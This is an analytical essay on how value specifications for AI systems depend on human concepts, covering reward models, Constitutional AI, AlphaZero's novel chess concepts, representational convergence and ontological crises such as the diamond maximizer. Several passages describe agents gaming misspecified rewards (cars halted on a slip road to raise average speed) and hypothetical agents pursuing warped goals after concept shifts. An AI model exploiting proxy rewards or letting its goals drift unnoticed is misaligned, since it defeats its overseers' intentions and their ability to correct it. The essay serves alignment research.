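# Specifying values for AI systems that form concepts their designers lack

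## What does a value specification take from the concepts of the people who write it?

A *value specification* is an account of what an AI system acting on people's behalf should aim at and avoid. It can be a mathematical formula, a trained model that scores the system's outputs, or a written rule such as "do not harm the user". Whoever writes it has to use concepts they already have. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what people value, and even what they can value, depends on the concepts they use to understand the world. A machine-learning system forms its own concepts during training, and nothing guarantees that they match its designers'. Where they differ, a value stated in the designers' concepts may pick out the wrong things when the system interprets it using its own, or nothing at all.

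### Concepts, ontologies and representations

A *concept* is a way of grouping situations that a person or system uses to predict, judge or act. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call a concept a "unit of knowledge" and give the beak as an example. Someone who has grasped the concept can then identify beaks in birds. The *extension* of a concept is the set of cases it applies to, which in this example is all beaks.

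People already group things differently from one another. Russian speakers must choose between a word for lighter blue and a word for darker blue, while English speakers call both "blue". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate having a word for a distinction from being able to make it. English speakers can see the difference between the two shades even though they have no single everyday word for the lighter one.

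An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A forecaster's ontology contains pressure fronts and humidity, while a farmer's may contain good drying days. A *world model* adds rules for how these things change, so that the agent can predict the results of its actions. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "model" and "ontology" interchangeably and works with a very simple kind of model. The agent acts, the model moves with some probability to a new state, and that state produces an observation. The agent never sees the state and has to infer it from the observation, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. A quantity inferred in this way is called a *latent variable*.

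A *utility function* gives each state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. In de Blanc's example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor of four places, so the place at that end gets 1 and the other three get 0.

If a neural network has concepts, they must exist as patterns of activity. An *internal representation* is a pattern that tracks some regularity and affects what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three tests for internal representations from earlier work by Harding. Researchers could apply these tests to a pattern in a language model that they suspect represents the property of being written in French.

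- Information: from the pattern alone, they can tell whether the input is French.
- Use: when they remove that information, the model gets worse at tasks that depend on it.
- Misrepresentation: when they insert the pattern while the model reads English, the model becomes more likely to treat the text as French.

The last test matters because a pattern that could never misrepresent French would hardly be *about* French. The tests also show why a system's vocabulary is weak evidence of its concepts. A model can use the word "harm" fluently without having any internal pattern that applies to the same things as people's concept of harm.

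### Three ways of writing a value down

A utility function written by hand depends the most, and the most visibly, on its programmer's concepts. The programmer assigns a number to each possible state, which, as de Blanc points out, requires understanding the list of states. Programmers usually understand an ontology they designed, but they may well not understand one that an agent has learned from experience. An agent that replaces the designed ontology with a learned one faces an *ontological crisis*, because its goal may not be well defined in the new ontology.

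Nobody can list the possible states of a conversation, so developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. No one has to define "helpful", because the reward model learns the concept, including its limits, from people's choices. For example, if the people comparing answers do not distinguish an honest "I don't know" from an evasive one, the reward model cannot learn the distinction from their choices.

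Other things enter through the choices too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models an imperfect reward as a mixture,

$$r(x,z) = \alpha\, q(x,z) + (1-\alpha)\, s(x,z),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the answer, $q$ the true acceptability of the answer and $s$ a spurious feature that the comparison data happen to reward. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned with acceptability. If raters tended to choose the longer answer, $s$ would be length, and a language model trained hard against $r$ would drift towards long answers whether or not they were good ones.

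*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a more general definition. Let $r^*$ be what developers want and $\tilde r$ the proxy they train on. The reward is misspecified whenever $\tilde r$ does not preserve the ordering given by $r^*$. Both formalisms assume that $q$ and $r^*$ have a value for every possible output. This is harmless as long as people's concepts cover the outputs in question. But if nobody has a concept for some kind of output, there may be no settled fact about how people would rank it. The gap $r^* - \tilde r$ would then be undefined for that output, which is a different problem from a large gap.

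A written list of principles looks like the most explicit of the three, since anyone can read it. The best-known method of training on one is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the original revises the answer. Developers train a new model on the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers use its judgments as the signal for reinforcement learning. People write the word "harm" in the principles, but what it covers depends on how a model interprets it, both when criticising answers and when comparing them. The paper observes that a model may read "minimize harm" as physical harm only, or include emotional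 and reputational harm, and may switch between these readings unpredictably.

*Claude's Constitution* is a current value specification. Anthropic released it on 21 January 2026 and uses it directly in training, including to rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. The document deliberately leaves most ethical terms undefined, and such a term is generally meant to signify "whatever it normally does when used in that context". Anthropic explicitly assumes that Claude's reasoning will draw on human concepts by default because human text played such a large part in its training. That seems a reasonable bet, and ordinary usage would probably work better than a page of definitions. But relying on ordinary usage means that most of the specification's content lies outside the document, in the concepts a reader brings to the text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*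 (2026) similarly objects that Constitutional AI offers no way to predict what a model will do in a new context beyond approximating from the general sense of the words. It proposes attaching to each principle human decisions on particular cases, drawn from diverse settings and cultures.

Work by He and colleagues gives some evidence of how far models share that general sense of the words. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier Anthropic constitution and asked five open models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85% for a rule about recognising a right to equal and fair treatment and for another about desiring only humanity's benefit.

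These numbers should be discounted somewhat. A single dissenter out of five counts as disagreement, and many of the rules have little bearing on an ordinary chat, so some of the split is probably over whether a rule applies at all. The models were also of middling size and well behind today's strongest, and they were compared only with each other, which doesn't show how often people would disagree. But the models judged each rule by itself, so they disagreed about what the same words cover, not about which rule takes priority.

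### Wrong weights and different groupings

A system can fail to act on a stated value in two quite different ways, and a toy formula keeps them apart. Suppose a system scores a situation $x$ by

$$V(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[x \in E_i],$$

where $E_i$ is the extension of the $i$-th value concept, the bracket counts 1 if $x$ falls inside it and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight attached to it, negative for bad things. A system with *wrong weights* has the right $E_i$ and the wrong $w_i$. It recognises a breach of privacy as well as anyone and gives it too little importance. A system with *different groupings* has the wrong $E_i$, and its weights may be perfect.

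A hospital system might have a rule that it must never share a patient's record without consent. The staff use "consent" to mean that the patient understood the request and agreed. In the training cases, everyone who ticked the consent box had also understood the request, so a system that groups cases by the ticked box gets them all right. If a heavily sedated patient then ticks the box, the system counts this as consent, but the staff would not. Giving consent more weight does not help, because the system would only apply the wrong concept more strictly. Asking the system whether consent matters does not help either, because it would truthfully answer yes while still using the wrong concept.

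Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) give the nearest experimental treatment of this distinction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments and sorted most of the faults into two types. In a *misweighting*, the proxy and the true reward contain the same considerations but weight them differently. In an *ontological* misspecification, they use different considerations to capture the same concept. Congestion, for instance, could mean long average commutes or low average speed. When Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with speed in a simulated motorway merge, agents with small networks let their cars join the traffic, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but so did average commute time, because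 the cars on the slip road were stuck.

Three of the four ontological faults lowered the true reward, compared with one of the four misweightings. The ninth fault, monitoring only part of the road network, also lowered it. Eight cases are too few to support much of a conclusion, particularly as the sorting is debatable. One of the "ontological" faults leaves political cost out of a pandemic policy, which one could equally call giving it a weight of zero. A more important limit is that the researchers made the substitution when they wrote the reward, and the agents' own concepts played no part. The traffic case does establish that two measures which look interchangeable to a designer can diverge sharply once an agent optimises one of them hard enough.

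Rane and colleagues study how a person's concepts affect *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what that person values. Someone who does not know what a bike lane is may stand in one, and a naive observer might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. In another example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but the only way to the bakery is through a building she does not know is unlocked. She therefore buys her coffee at the fast-food place, and an observer who assumes she knows the same routes he does wrongly infers that she prefers the fast-food place.

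The researchers simulated this with mazes. An observer that inferred only rewards concluded, confidently but wrongly, that the simulated walker preferred the goal it visited more often. An observer that also inferred whether the walker understood the passages identified the preference correctly, even though the walker had reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A hundred human participants given the same task made judgments much closer to the second observer's than to the first's. The mazes involve only one distinction, passable or not, and real differences in concepts will rarely be so simple. Still, they show that *concept alignment*, agreement on how to group situations, is separate from agreement on what is good, and that a mistake about how someone groups situations can look like a disagreement about what is good.

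*Value drift* here means any change in what a system in effect pursues that nobody decided on. This includes changes in the weights $w_i$ and changes in which cases a value word covers, even if the word stays the same. If the hospital retrains its system and the new version accepts a relative's tick as the patient's consent, the system's values have drifted, although the rule's wording and weight are unchanged. If the hospital had decided that relatives may consent, the same change would be a revision of policy. Because this kind of drift doesn't alter the wording of the rule, someone has to test borderline cases to find it.

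### Where a machine's concepts stand in relation to human ones

How well people can detect and repair a difference in groupings depends on whether they have, or could acquire, the concept the machine is using. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the set of concepts a machine can understand and $C_H$ for the set its human interpreter can understand, so $C_M \setminus C_H$ contains the concepts that only the machine can understand. Schut and colleagues use $M$ and $H$ in much the same way. Conversely, $C_H \setminus C_M$ contains the concepts that people have and the machine lacks. A value stated in one of those concepts corresponds to nothing in the machine until the machine learns the concept. The concepts the machine does have fall into three cases.

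1. The system uses a human concept, one in $C_M \cap C_H$. This happens even without human examples. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts are accurately recoverable from its network. A value stated in such a concept has something to attach to.

2. The system uses a new concept that people can learn, one in $C_M \setminus C_H$ that yields to effort, translation or good examples. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts of this kind in AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. Once people have learned the concept they can decide how they value what it picks out, and the concept has moved into $C_H$.

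3. The system uses a concept that nobody can adequately explain in human terms, an *untranslatable concept*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts" and write $C_A$ for the set of them, a subset of $C_M \setminus C_H$; Pierucci and colleagues speak of "xeno-representations". Researchers might locate such a concept in a network and manipulate it without being able to state what it groups together. Whether trained models contain any is, as Pierucci and colleagues say themselves, an empirical question.

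The notation is a simplification. The set $C_H$ differs from person to person, and a grandmaster's contains chess concepts that a beginner's does not. Near-matches are also hard to place. The hospital system's concept of "consent" agrees with the staff's in almost every case they will ever see, but strictly it is a different concept with the same name. If none of the staff has thought of grouping cases that way, it belongs in $C_M \setminus C_H$, although anyone checking it against ordinary records would put it in the intersection.

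## Do learned systems form concepts that people lack?

Chess provides the best-studied case. The self-taught AlphaZero shares many concepts with human players but plays far better than any of them. Its extra strength might come entirely from calculating far more continuations than a human can, or partly from ways of grouping positions that human players don't have. Schut and colleagues tried to find such concepts and teach them to people. Chess suits this purpose because its long history gives a good estimate of what people know, and because it is easier to check whether a concept is useful in chess than in medicine.

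### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search. The network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's internal activity, described by a vector $v$. Under this assumption, the product $v^\top z$ measures how much of the concept a position contains, where $z$ is the network's activity for that position.

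The search gave them a way to find directions that nobody had named. For a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that it had also explored. They then looked for a vector, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that ranked the preferred continuation at least as high at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

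Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity $t$ moves into the preferred and the worse continuation, $T$ is the length of the continuation, and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries. A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality, so any working version has to exclude it. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

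The researchers looked where new concepts seemed likely. To favour concepts that AlphaZero had acquired late in training, they used positions in which two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. (A player with a 75-point advantage is expected to score about 60%.) They also compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activity spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, even though the board positions were slightly less varied in AlphaZero's games. The difference is only about 5%, but it suggests that AlphaZero's play contains patterns that human play does not.

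This procedure yields many vectors, at least some of which capture familiar concepts or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters. To test whether a concept was *teachable*, they collected positions that exemplified it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

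To test whether a concept was *novel*, the researchers tried to reconstruct its vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of all candidates passed both filters.

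One surviving concept involves manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. In one example, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side where they are already attacking an exposed king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away to regroup on the other side. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

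Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

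| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and scores were as likely to fall as to rise, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still happen about 11% of the time. The paper reports a stronger result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Given eight rises, two falls and a total gain of eleven puzzles, it can't be much below 0.3, so the average gain is a little under three standard errors above zero instead of seven.

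A more serious problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. Some student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway. Their reply is plausible, but it doesn't replace a control group, and they themselves call the result a proof of concept.

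The novelty of the concepts is also debatable. The grandmasters found a quarter of the moves before any teaching, and the ideas involved were mostly familiar. For one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of its puzzles, White moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in Black's pawns, which later makes it possible to sacrifice the queen. In another, a quiet queen move prepares White to give up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural". Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but treating these positions as the same kind of position seems new, and a new grouping of familiar ideas is still a new concept.

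Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear to humans what the two puzzles have in common, and they suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new word. If the grandmaster did learn this concept, people can learn to recognise a machine's concept before anyone can define it. Recognising the concept would be enough to judge particular cases, but not to write a rule that uses it.

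The study therefore makes it likely that a trained system can have useful concepts that the best human experts lack, and it gives weaker evidence that those experts can learn some of them from examples. It provides little evidence about how common such concepts are, because the researchers selected them for being new and teachable. The failure of 97.6% of candidates at the first filter does not show that people cannot learn those concepts, since that filter tested only whether another network could learn them.

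### Whether networks converge on the same picture of the world

AlphaZero mastered a single game, whereas a system that has to predict photographs, conversations and scientific papers may have less freedom in how it groups things, because the same world produced them all. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows, and better networks recover more of the reality behind them. If human concepts also reflect the structure of the world, more capable systems might come to share them, and restating values in new concepts would become less of a problem as systems improved.

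Comparing two networks directly is difficult, because the numbers inside them have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network treats as similar. For every item $i$ in a set of $n$, they find its $k$ nearest neighbours in network $A$, written $N_k^A(i)$, and in network $B$, and average the overlap:

$$m_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

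If four of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a harbour in one network are also among the ten nearest in the other, that photograph scores 0.4. The measure can also compare a vision model with a language model if each picture has a caption. The vision model processes the pictures, the language model processes the captions, and the researchers count how many neighbours each picture shares with its caption.

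They applied this measure to 78 vision models and found that those which did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. Using captioned images from Wikipedia, they also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of vision models, even though it had not been trained on images. Their main explanation is that each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports this with a theorem and identifies the diversity of tasks as the key factor. If this explanation is right, AlphaZero, which was trained on a single task, may be a poor guide to how far a general-purpose model's concepts will differ from ours.

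Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the measured convergence was a statistical artefact. Some common measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities across all items give positive scores even to unrelated networks. This inflation grows with the *width* of the networks, meaning how many numbers they use to represent each item, relative to the number of items. Larger networks are usually wider, so their scores can rise even when their representations are no more alike. *Depth* also inflates scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances to score highly by luck.

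Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items, so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layer. Doing this many times shows what scores chance alone produces. If $\tau$ is a score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

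They then repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. With linear centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. With the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. That measure is much harder to inflate, because two unrelated networks of any width would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours by chance. However, the distances to those neighbours differed between networks. For example, two networks might both place wolves next to huskies, but much closer together in one than in the other.

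The figure of 0.85 means that more capable language models tend to share more neighbours with vision models, not that they share 85% of them. The language models tested were early open ones, well behind current systems, so the trend could have continued, levelled off or reversed since.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes this, finding that some relations among items also converge across the whole set. But it finds that convergence weakens at both scales as the required agreement in distances becomes stricter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what representations converge to. These positions are closer than they sound, because capable networks do resemble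 each other in which things they treat as related. The evidence of similarity is weaker when the comparison is more exact.

Small differences between concepts matter when specifying values. Two systems can agree on the ten nearest neighbours of nearly every case and still draw the boundary of "consent" in different places, because a boundary can run between close neighbours. Many values also concern people's actions and their consequences, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models of how actions change the world as largely unexplored.

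### Why agreement between models does not show that people share the concept

Even if all networks converged on the same concepts, people might not share them. In the chess study, for example, a trained student network chose AlphaZero's move more often than it had before training, on positions it had not seen, so the two networks had come to agree on how to handle positions of that kind. The researchers still had to test grandmasters separately to find out whether they would recognise such positions.

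Pierucci and colleagues make the general point that whether different models share a distinction is a separate question from whether people can understand it. Two models might both use a distinction that nobody can describe, while one found in only a single model might be easy to explain once someone had noticed it.

Models could also agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of reality. They often learn from similar data with similar objectives, and Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to these shared factors. Models trained on human text may well learn human concepts because people's descriptions of the world use them, not because any good learner would form them. Tests in areas that people have written little about would help distinguish these explanations. Tests on Wikipedia images can't, because someone has already chosen to describe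 each image.

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which two agents' latent variables must correspond, but comparing networks with each other doesn't test whether people and machines meet those conditions. A direct test has to include people. Huh and colleagues briefly discuss studies which find that networks resemble brain activity and that people and networks partly agree on which images look alike. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if networks and brains approach the same representation, the factors that make networks resemble each other, such as size and competence, should also make them resemble brains. Networks could become more alike without becoming more like people if, for example, they all came to use some fine detail of images that human vision ignores.

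Evidence that networks resemble brains calls for similar caution. A similarity score averaged over thousands of ordinary images or sentences can be high even if people and the network disagree about a small class of unusual cases, and those may be the cases where a value specification gives the wrong answer.

### The conjecture that untranslatable concepts are few

So networks can have concepts that people lack, and convergence does not rule out that some of these are untranslatable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that such concepts matter little in practice. Their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is that people can understand the algorithms neural networks use to generalise to cases that were not in their training data. If they are right, networks vitally depend on few untranslatable concepts.

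Their account of explanation gives the conjecture some support. Observations have structure when a shorter description can reproduce them, as one equation and a starting position reproduce the whole motion of an ideal pendulum. Networks generalise to the extent that they learn such structure from their data. People also understand things by finding compact descriptions of them, so a person and a network that both succeed have found the same general kind of description.

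But compactness doesn't guarantee that people can understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a compressed computer file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. A network's internal description of the world could likewise be compact but consist of thousands of quantities that interact too closely for anyone to explain one at a time. The conjecture therefore also depends on the doubtful claim that the descriptions networks learn suit human minds.

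They also argue that without the principle, mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal mechanisms, would be intractable. That may give researchers a reason to assume the principle is true, but it is not evidence for it. Better evidence comes from cases in which useful concepts turned out to be human ones. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts became readable from the network around the time its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. Nothing in its training rewarded resemblance to people, so human concepts seem to be useful to a strong player, at least in chess.

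Evidence against the conjecture would be harder to obtain. Suppose a pattern in a network responded consistently to some class of inputs, and removing it made the network much worse on new cases. If people still couldn't predict when the pattern would appear after studying many examples, hearing every explanation anyone could devise and practising at length, it would be a good candidate for an untranslatable concept, though someone might still explain it later. Because the conjecture allows for a few exceptions, refuting it would take many such candidates, or a trend in which more capable networks depended on more of them. Counting unexplained patterns would not be enough, because some may be unimportant to the network and others may just not have been studied yet.

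By this standard, the chess results are weak evidence either way. Scores did not rise on five of the 13 concepts, but that could easily be chance, given that the pupils had four puzzles before teaching, at most four after it, and limited time to study. The eight successes do not show that people in general could learn the concepts, because the pupils were among the top 0.004% of ranked players. A concept that only such players can grasp is of little use to a committee deciding whether it approves of what a machine is doing.

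The conjecture covers only vital concepts, which also limits how much it could help with specifying values. Researchers would most naturally call a concept vital if the network performs much worse without it, but a concept can barely affect performance and still determine what happens in the cases people care about most. Very few patients tick a consent form while heavily sedated, so whatever distinction leads the hospital's system to accept those forms hardly affects its overall accuracy. The conjecture is also about how networks generalise, and, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, networks sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics instead. If one of those heuristics determined how the system treated the sedated patient, the staff might be unable to understand what the system had counted as consent, even if the conjecture were true.

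## What happens to a goal when the concepts it is stated in are replaced?

A system that keeps learning may develop better concepts than the ones its designers used to state its goal. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can calculate the temperature in any state it considers and score that state. When the agent learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer fundamental in its ontology, which may not include them at all, but its rule for scoring states still refers to their movement. The agent now predicts the world better but can no longer tell which of the predicted outcomes is the good one.

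An agent whose goal is stated in terms of temperature faces an ontological crisis when it adopts quantum physics, and it has to resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goal. A good resolution exists in this case, because physicists have a definition of temperature that works in quantum physics and agrees with the old one in ordinary conditions. But nobody told the agent to look for such a definition, and better predictions alone don't show it which definition its designers would accept.

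People also lose concepts that their goals depended on. Rao Pärnpuu's *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because of what the Bible teaches, then loses her faith and goes on helping them out of common decency. Pärnpuu points out that people usually have several reasons for what they do, so a goal can survive the loss of one of them. An agent with a single utility function has no second reason to keep pursuing its goal.

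### The diamond maximizer

The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a case in which the goal seems as simple as possible. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital from February 2016 or earlier, describes the task of writing a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program may use unlimited computing power, and its designers don't have to define happiness or fairness. The remaining problem is *ontology identification*, which means making the goal refer to the same thing in the world however the agent represents that world.

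Yudkowsky starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly rational learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its inputs in response to its actions. It rules out the programs that mispredicted past inputs and gives more weight to the simpler ones among the rest. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, it then acts to maximise its expected total future reward, and this reward is one of its inputs. No real computer could run AIXI, but it helps show which problems would remain even with unlimited computing power.

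To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, a programmer would have to replace the reward with a count of diamonds. The count would have to come from inside AIXI's predicting programs, because they are its only model of the world. The programmer knows that the programs' outputs are predictions of what AIXI's webcam will send, but their inner workings have no predetermined meaning. One program might contain a list of atoms in some unknown format. Another, in Yudkowsky's most extreme example, might simulate a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves, and give that civilisation a motive to predict the webcam data. To count diamonds there, the programmer's rule would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and it would work only if those thoughts included an estimate of the diamonds in the world outside. No general rule can extract the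 number of diamonds from an arbitrary successful program.

The argument covers all possible programs at once, so it doesn't show that the search would fail in a particular neural network. Researchers have recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, for example. But if a goal depends on such a search, the search must still work after the network has changed.

### An agent that believes only in classical atoms

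Yudkowsky then makes the search trivial by restricting what the agent can believe. Suppose its programmers know the physics of about 1900, which has atoms but no nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, an agent that considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, all written in one format. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and each object comes with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility of a state $s$ is then

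$$U(s) = \text{the number of type-6 objects in } s \text{ bonded to exactly four type-6 objects}.$$

The programmers can apply this function to any future the agent can imagine. To set aside other difficulties, Yudkowsky assumes that the simulated physics reproduces everything the programmers have observed, and that the agent knows how simulated light reaching its webcam turns into data.

Now the agent observes a quantum experiment. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds made of those. This is *rebinding*, attaching the old value to something in the new ontology, and de Blanc's translation method attempts it for very small models. AIXI-atomic can't do it, because none of its hypotheses contains nuclei. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer, built of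 classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. If that were true, every diamond on Earth would be a pattern in the computer's memory, so AIXI-atomic would try to increase the number of diamonds outside the simulation, the only ones that would count. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what behaviour this would lead to, but there is no reason to expect the agent to make diamonds.

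An obvious repair is to let the agent believe in quantum universes too. A companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, explains why this changes nothing if the utility function stays the same. It finds no type-6 objects in a quantum universe, so it gives all quantum universes the same score, $c$. Let $A$ be the hypotheses in which carbon atoms are fundamental and $Q$ the ones in which they are not. The expected utility of a plan $\pi$ is

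$$EU(\pi) = P(A)\,E[U \mid A, \pi] + P(Q)\,c.$$

The probabilities $P(A)$ and $P(Q)$ describe what the agent believes before it acts, so they are the same for every plan. The second term therefore adds the same amount to each plan, and the ranking depends only on how the plans do if $A$ is true. An otherwise identical agent that gave $Q$ zero probability would rank the plans the same way.

Suppose the evidence has lowered $P(A)$ to one in a million, and $c$ is zero. A plan that fills the solar system with ordinary diamond scores nothing. A plan that would raise the count outside the supposed simulation by a single atom has an expected gain of a millionth of a point, so the agent prefers it. An agent that cares only about fundamental carbon therefore acts as if it believed only in fundamental carbon, even if its understanding of physics is excellent.

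### Four kinds of failure

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems of different difficulty. He sorts them mainly by how the old model relates to the new one. Someone writing a value specification may find it more useful to ask what has happened to the term the goal was stated in.

*The term refers to nothing.* Pärnpuu mentions a program that has to find his sister when he has no sister, and a medieval machine that fights disease by killing witches. Under the formula above, unless the machine gives witches a probability of exactly zero, the small remaining probability determines everything it does. It could use all its resources hunting witches in a world that it is almost certain contains none. If the probability is exactly zero, every outcome the machine can bring about scores the same, and it might simply stop. In a typology that Pärnpuu reproduces,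 Stuart Armstrong rates an agent that can no longer influence its own utility as a low danger.

A term in the goal can split into two concepts. An agent might have the goal of maximising the number of hours people spend happy. In Newton's physics an hour is the same for everyone, but in Einstein's a fast traveller's clock runs slow compared with clocks on Earth. If "hours" means hours on Earth's clocks, the agent should send happy people off at close to the speed of light, because their happiness would then last more Earth hours. If it means hours on each person's own clock, and the agent has to finish by a fixed date on Earth, it should keep them from travelling. Both readings fit everything the designers had in mind, just as "carbon" fits both common carbon and the heavier carbon-14.

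*A term can keep its name while the things it applies to change.* Pärnpuu notes that a few hundred years ago, "person" in several parts of the world did not include slaves. A machine that learned the word then and never revised it would seem to us disastrously wrong, although nothing inside it had changed. The machine's use of a term can also change, as when the hospital's retrained system starts to accept a relative's tick as the patient's consent. In both cases the agent can still score every state it encounters, so nothing prompts it to ask anyone. Armstrong's typology gives its highest danger rating to a new utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to detect. The ratings are informal judgments, but the reasoning behind this one is sound, since people would probably notice an agent that had started hunting witches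 well before they noticed one that had slightly changed whom it counted as a person.

*The agent keeps the old ontology and grows confused.* One can object that an agent like AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis. If its *prior* (the probabilities it starts from) and its utility function cover only states described in one ontology, no evidence can take it outside that ontology. It will either predict worse and worse or, if the prior is rich enough, model the strange observations in terms of the old ontology. In both cases, its utility function still applies unchanged.

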